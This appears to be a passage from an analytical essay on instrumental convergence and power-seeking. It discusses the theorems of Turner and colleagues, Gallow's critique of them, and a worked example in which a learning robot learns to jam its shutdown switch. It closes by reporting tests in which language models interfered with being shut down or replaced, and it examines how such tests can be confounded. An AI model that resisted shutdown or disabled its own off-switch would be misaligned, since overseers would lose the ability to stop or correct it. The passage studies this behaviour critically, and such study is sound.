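The argument about resources has the same structure. Omohundro says that space, time, energy and matter help with almost all goals, and that an agent doesn't automatically care whom it hurts in getting them. The argument works only if more resources would improve the agent's chances and are worth what it must give up to get them.

Even a modest goal can meet the first condition. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as it counts the effort as no loss and has nothing better to do. If it counts the effort as even a small loss, it will eventually stop.

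The argument is strongest for a superintelligent agent with advanced technology and no serious rivals, since such an agent could acquire resources easily. Bostrom acknowledges that agents without the necessary technology may find that more resources aren't worth the effort, and that competition complicates the argument in ways researchers don't fully understand.

### Four places to end up

Omohundro and Bostrom say that self-protection helps with *most* goals, but neither counts goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a version that does count them. Their environment has finitely many states, each with a reward, and the agent can see which state it is in. They keep the environment fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

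Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it is switched off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hallway with three rooms, chooses one and stays there for ever. The rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so the reward for passing through the hallway doesn't matter. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four are on the right, so a robot that acts optimally goes right with probability 3/4.

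The proof uses a counting argument without probabilities. Suppose being off has a reward of 10 and the rooms have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, so that going left is optimal. Swapping the 10 with any room's reward makes going right optimal. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four end states, 6 make going left optimal and 18 make going right optimal.

The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome records how often the agent visits each state. If swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem also requires that the outcomes in these sets don't share states with the other outcomes that could be optimal. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown, since an agent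 that has shut down can't reach any other state.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over reward functions

V(s) is the largest discounted reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't change. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Going right therefore seeks power in this sense, although it gives the robot no power over anyone else. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense takes it away from other agents.

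### What the theorem assumes

A long horizon is one of the assumptions. If the robot discounts later rewards, the hallway's own reward matters too. With s for the off state's reward, h for the hallway's and m for the best room's, going right is better when (1 − γ)h + γm > s. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1/2 + γ/4:

| Discount factor | Chance that going right is optimal |
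|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 75% |

A robot that cares only about the next step compares one draw with another, so it has no tendency to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues observe the same thing about their own example.

The robot must also be able to choose its room. If the room were assigned at random, going right would be worth the average of three randomly drawn rewards. With evenly spread rewards, this average is as likely to be below the reward for being off as above it.

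The theorem treats being switched off like any other end state. Each of the four end states has a one in four chance of being the best, so the robot is just as unlikely to settle in any particular room. It tends to stay on because the model counts being off as one state and being on as several. If the model distinguished two off states, with the hallway light on or off, the best state would be on the right only three times in five. With three off states, there would be no tendency either way.

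Finally, the count gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be more common in practice. Developers don't assign rewards at random, and a company that wants its robot to stop when the work is done may give a high reward for stopping. The theorem shows that few of the possible reward functions favour shutdown, but it doesn't show whether people will choose one of those few.

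### Choosing without optimising

Real systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. They consider decision procedures with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads to the first set, rearranging that setting leads to the second. If each setting that leads to the first set can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to the second, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

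They illustrate this with a simplified version of Pac-Man with three outcomes. Pac-Man dies at once if he meets a ghost, and otherwise reaches either a cherry or an apple. A player that maximises utility survives for two thirds of the possible rankings of these outcomes. Another procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and leads Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1, so it survives for five of the six settings. A procedure that picks an outcome at random also meets the condition and survives two times in three. One that always goes to the ghost doesn't meet it, since no setting changes what it does.

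The random procedure shows that the result has little to do with agency. It survives more often than not because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and it would reach any other two outcomes just as often. The "tendency" in the theorem refers to how many settings lead to survival, and it doesn't require anything to act in order to survive. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, protects itself because it expects to win fewer games if it is shut down. The theorem covers both the robot and a random draw, so we can't use it to determine which of them we are dealing with.

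Turner and Tadepalli distinguish the training process, which takes in a reward function or some other setting, from the policy it produces. Retargetability is a property of the process, while seeking power is a property of the policy. So the process may produce power-seeking policies under most settings even though the policy a company releases doesn't seek power.

### From rewards to goals

Turner has also cautioned against treating the reward function used in training as the trained system's goal. A footnote in his paper with Tadepalli cites his 2022 argument that capable reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce networks best understood as optimising the reward. Rewards change a network during training but don't ensure that it will keep pursuing reward in unfamiliar situations. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accordingly limits the prediction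 to learned policies "insofar as" they optimise the rewards they were trained on.

A trained system can pursue a goal that its rewards didn't specify, as did the robot that learned to look for red things instead of doors. This weakens any direct inference from the theorem about optimal policies to trained systems. One possible reply is that the later theorem doesn't require the policy to optimise its reward, only that rearranging the rewards would have led training to produce suitably different behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable in this way, although they describe some of this as speculation. Their condition could fail if the network never came across some outcomes during training, because moving the rewards to those outcomes would then change nothing.

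### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow examines what would follow if we knew nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible ones and who always chooses what best satisfies them. For any two acts, her desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. If she makes only one decision, between two acts, she is therefore no more likely to protect herself than not.

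Gallow does find three biases. First, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because the value of an act with many possible results is an average over them, which tends to lie near the middle and is seldom the highest. Second, she is more likely to keep her present desires in many simple decisions. Suppose new desires would make her take tea instead of coffee. If she now prefers tea, the change makes no difference to what she gets, but if she now prefers coffee, she would get the drink she likes less. Third, she favours acts that give her more choices later.

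This last bias agrees with the four-state example. Sia has four plans at the junction, and three of them begin by going right. But Gallow argues that having more choices isn't the same as being safer. He imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to risk her life than to protect it.

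He also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the delivery.

Turner and colleagues' proofs assume that the agent's reward depends only on which states it visits. Gallow objects that a real agent might also care about which choice it makes. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for instance, may not want to interrupt its calculations to seize more computers, even if this would help it later.

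A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that Gallow's random desires are a poor guide to the goals an AI system would have. He treats Sia's desires about any two possible worlds as independent, so we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes another, even if the two differ by a single grain of sand. Most familiar goals give similar worlds similar value. Someone who wants paperclips, for example, will usually be helped by more steel. This reply seems right, but it also undermines the attempt to predict behaviour by counting all possible reward functions, because the prediction now depends on what the agent's actual goal is and how much being stopped would interfere with it. Gallow allows that training for a task may make a desire to perform that task more likely, though he sets this aside for the sake of argument, and he concludes that the question needs empirical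 work.

### What learning adds

Learning can provide some of what the arguments assume. Suppose the robot starts without a map, is never told what a switch is, and uses temporal-difference learning as it tries both routes past the guard many times. If a run that the guard interrupts counts as no reward, the estimate for walking straight past him settles near 4.5 and the estimate for jamming the switch approaches 8.1, so the robot learns to jam its switch.

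Now suppose the engineers throw away the records of interrupted runs. The robot then learns only from runs in which it reached the door. Its estimate for walking past the guard approaches 9, which is higher than 8.1, so it learns to leave the switch alone. The guard and the points for opening the door are the same as before, but the robot's feedback leaves out the points it loses when it is stopped.

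The robot can't learn from its own permanent shutdown, but a training process can if it continues after the robot stops, records the loss, and uses it to adjust the policy for the next run. A robot that learns during a single life has to get its information from other sources, such as temporary shutdowns, a map, or reports of what happened to other robots.

A robot that learns in this way may not acquire a general concern for survival. If engineers freeze its policy, it will keep jamming the switch even when the guard has gone home, and an observer could mistake this habit for a response to danger.

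### Experiments on language models

For several years, researchers have tested whether language models favour their own continuation. In recent tests, they typically give a model a task on a test computer or in a simulated workplace, and let it find out that somebody is about to shut it down or replace it. In some tests, models have interfered with the shutdown or taken other steps to avoid it. Trained systems can therefore behave this way without anyone directly asking them to, but the reason is often unclear.

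In many tests, the shutdown would prevent the model from finishing its task. A model that interferes may be following an instruction to finish the work. If it was also told to allow the shutdown, it may be resolving the conflict between the two instructions badly. Language models have also learned from stories about machines that resist being turned off, and a dramatic test may prompt them to continue such a story. Some may recognise that they are being tested. When a test leaves a model few ways to respond, how often it resists in the test is a poor estimate of how often it would resist in ordinary use.

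Researchers can help separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. They can schedule the shutdown for after the task is complete, state clearly which instruction takes priority, or threaten another program that the task depends on just as much. If the model protects the other program just as readily, or stops resisting once the work is done, it is probably protecting the task. To show that it favours its own continued operation, researchers would have to find that it still resists when it has nothing left to finish and an equally capable replacement is ready to take over.
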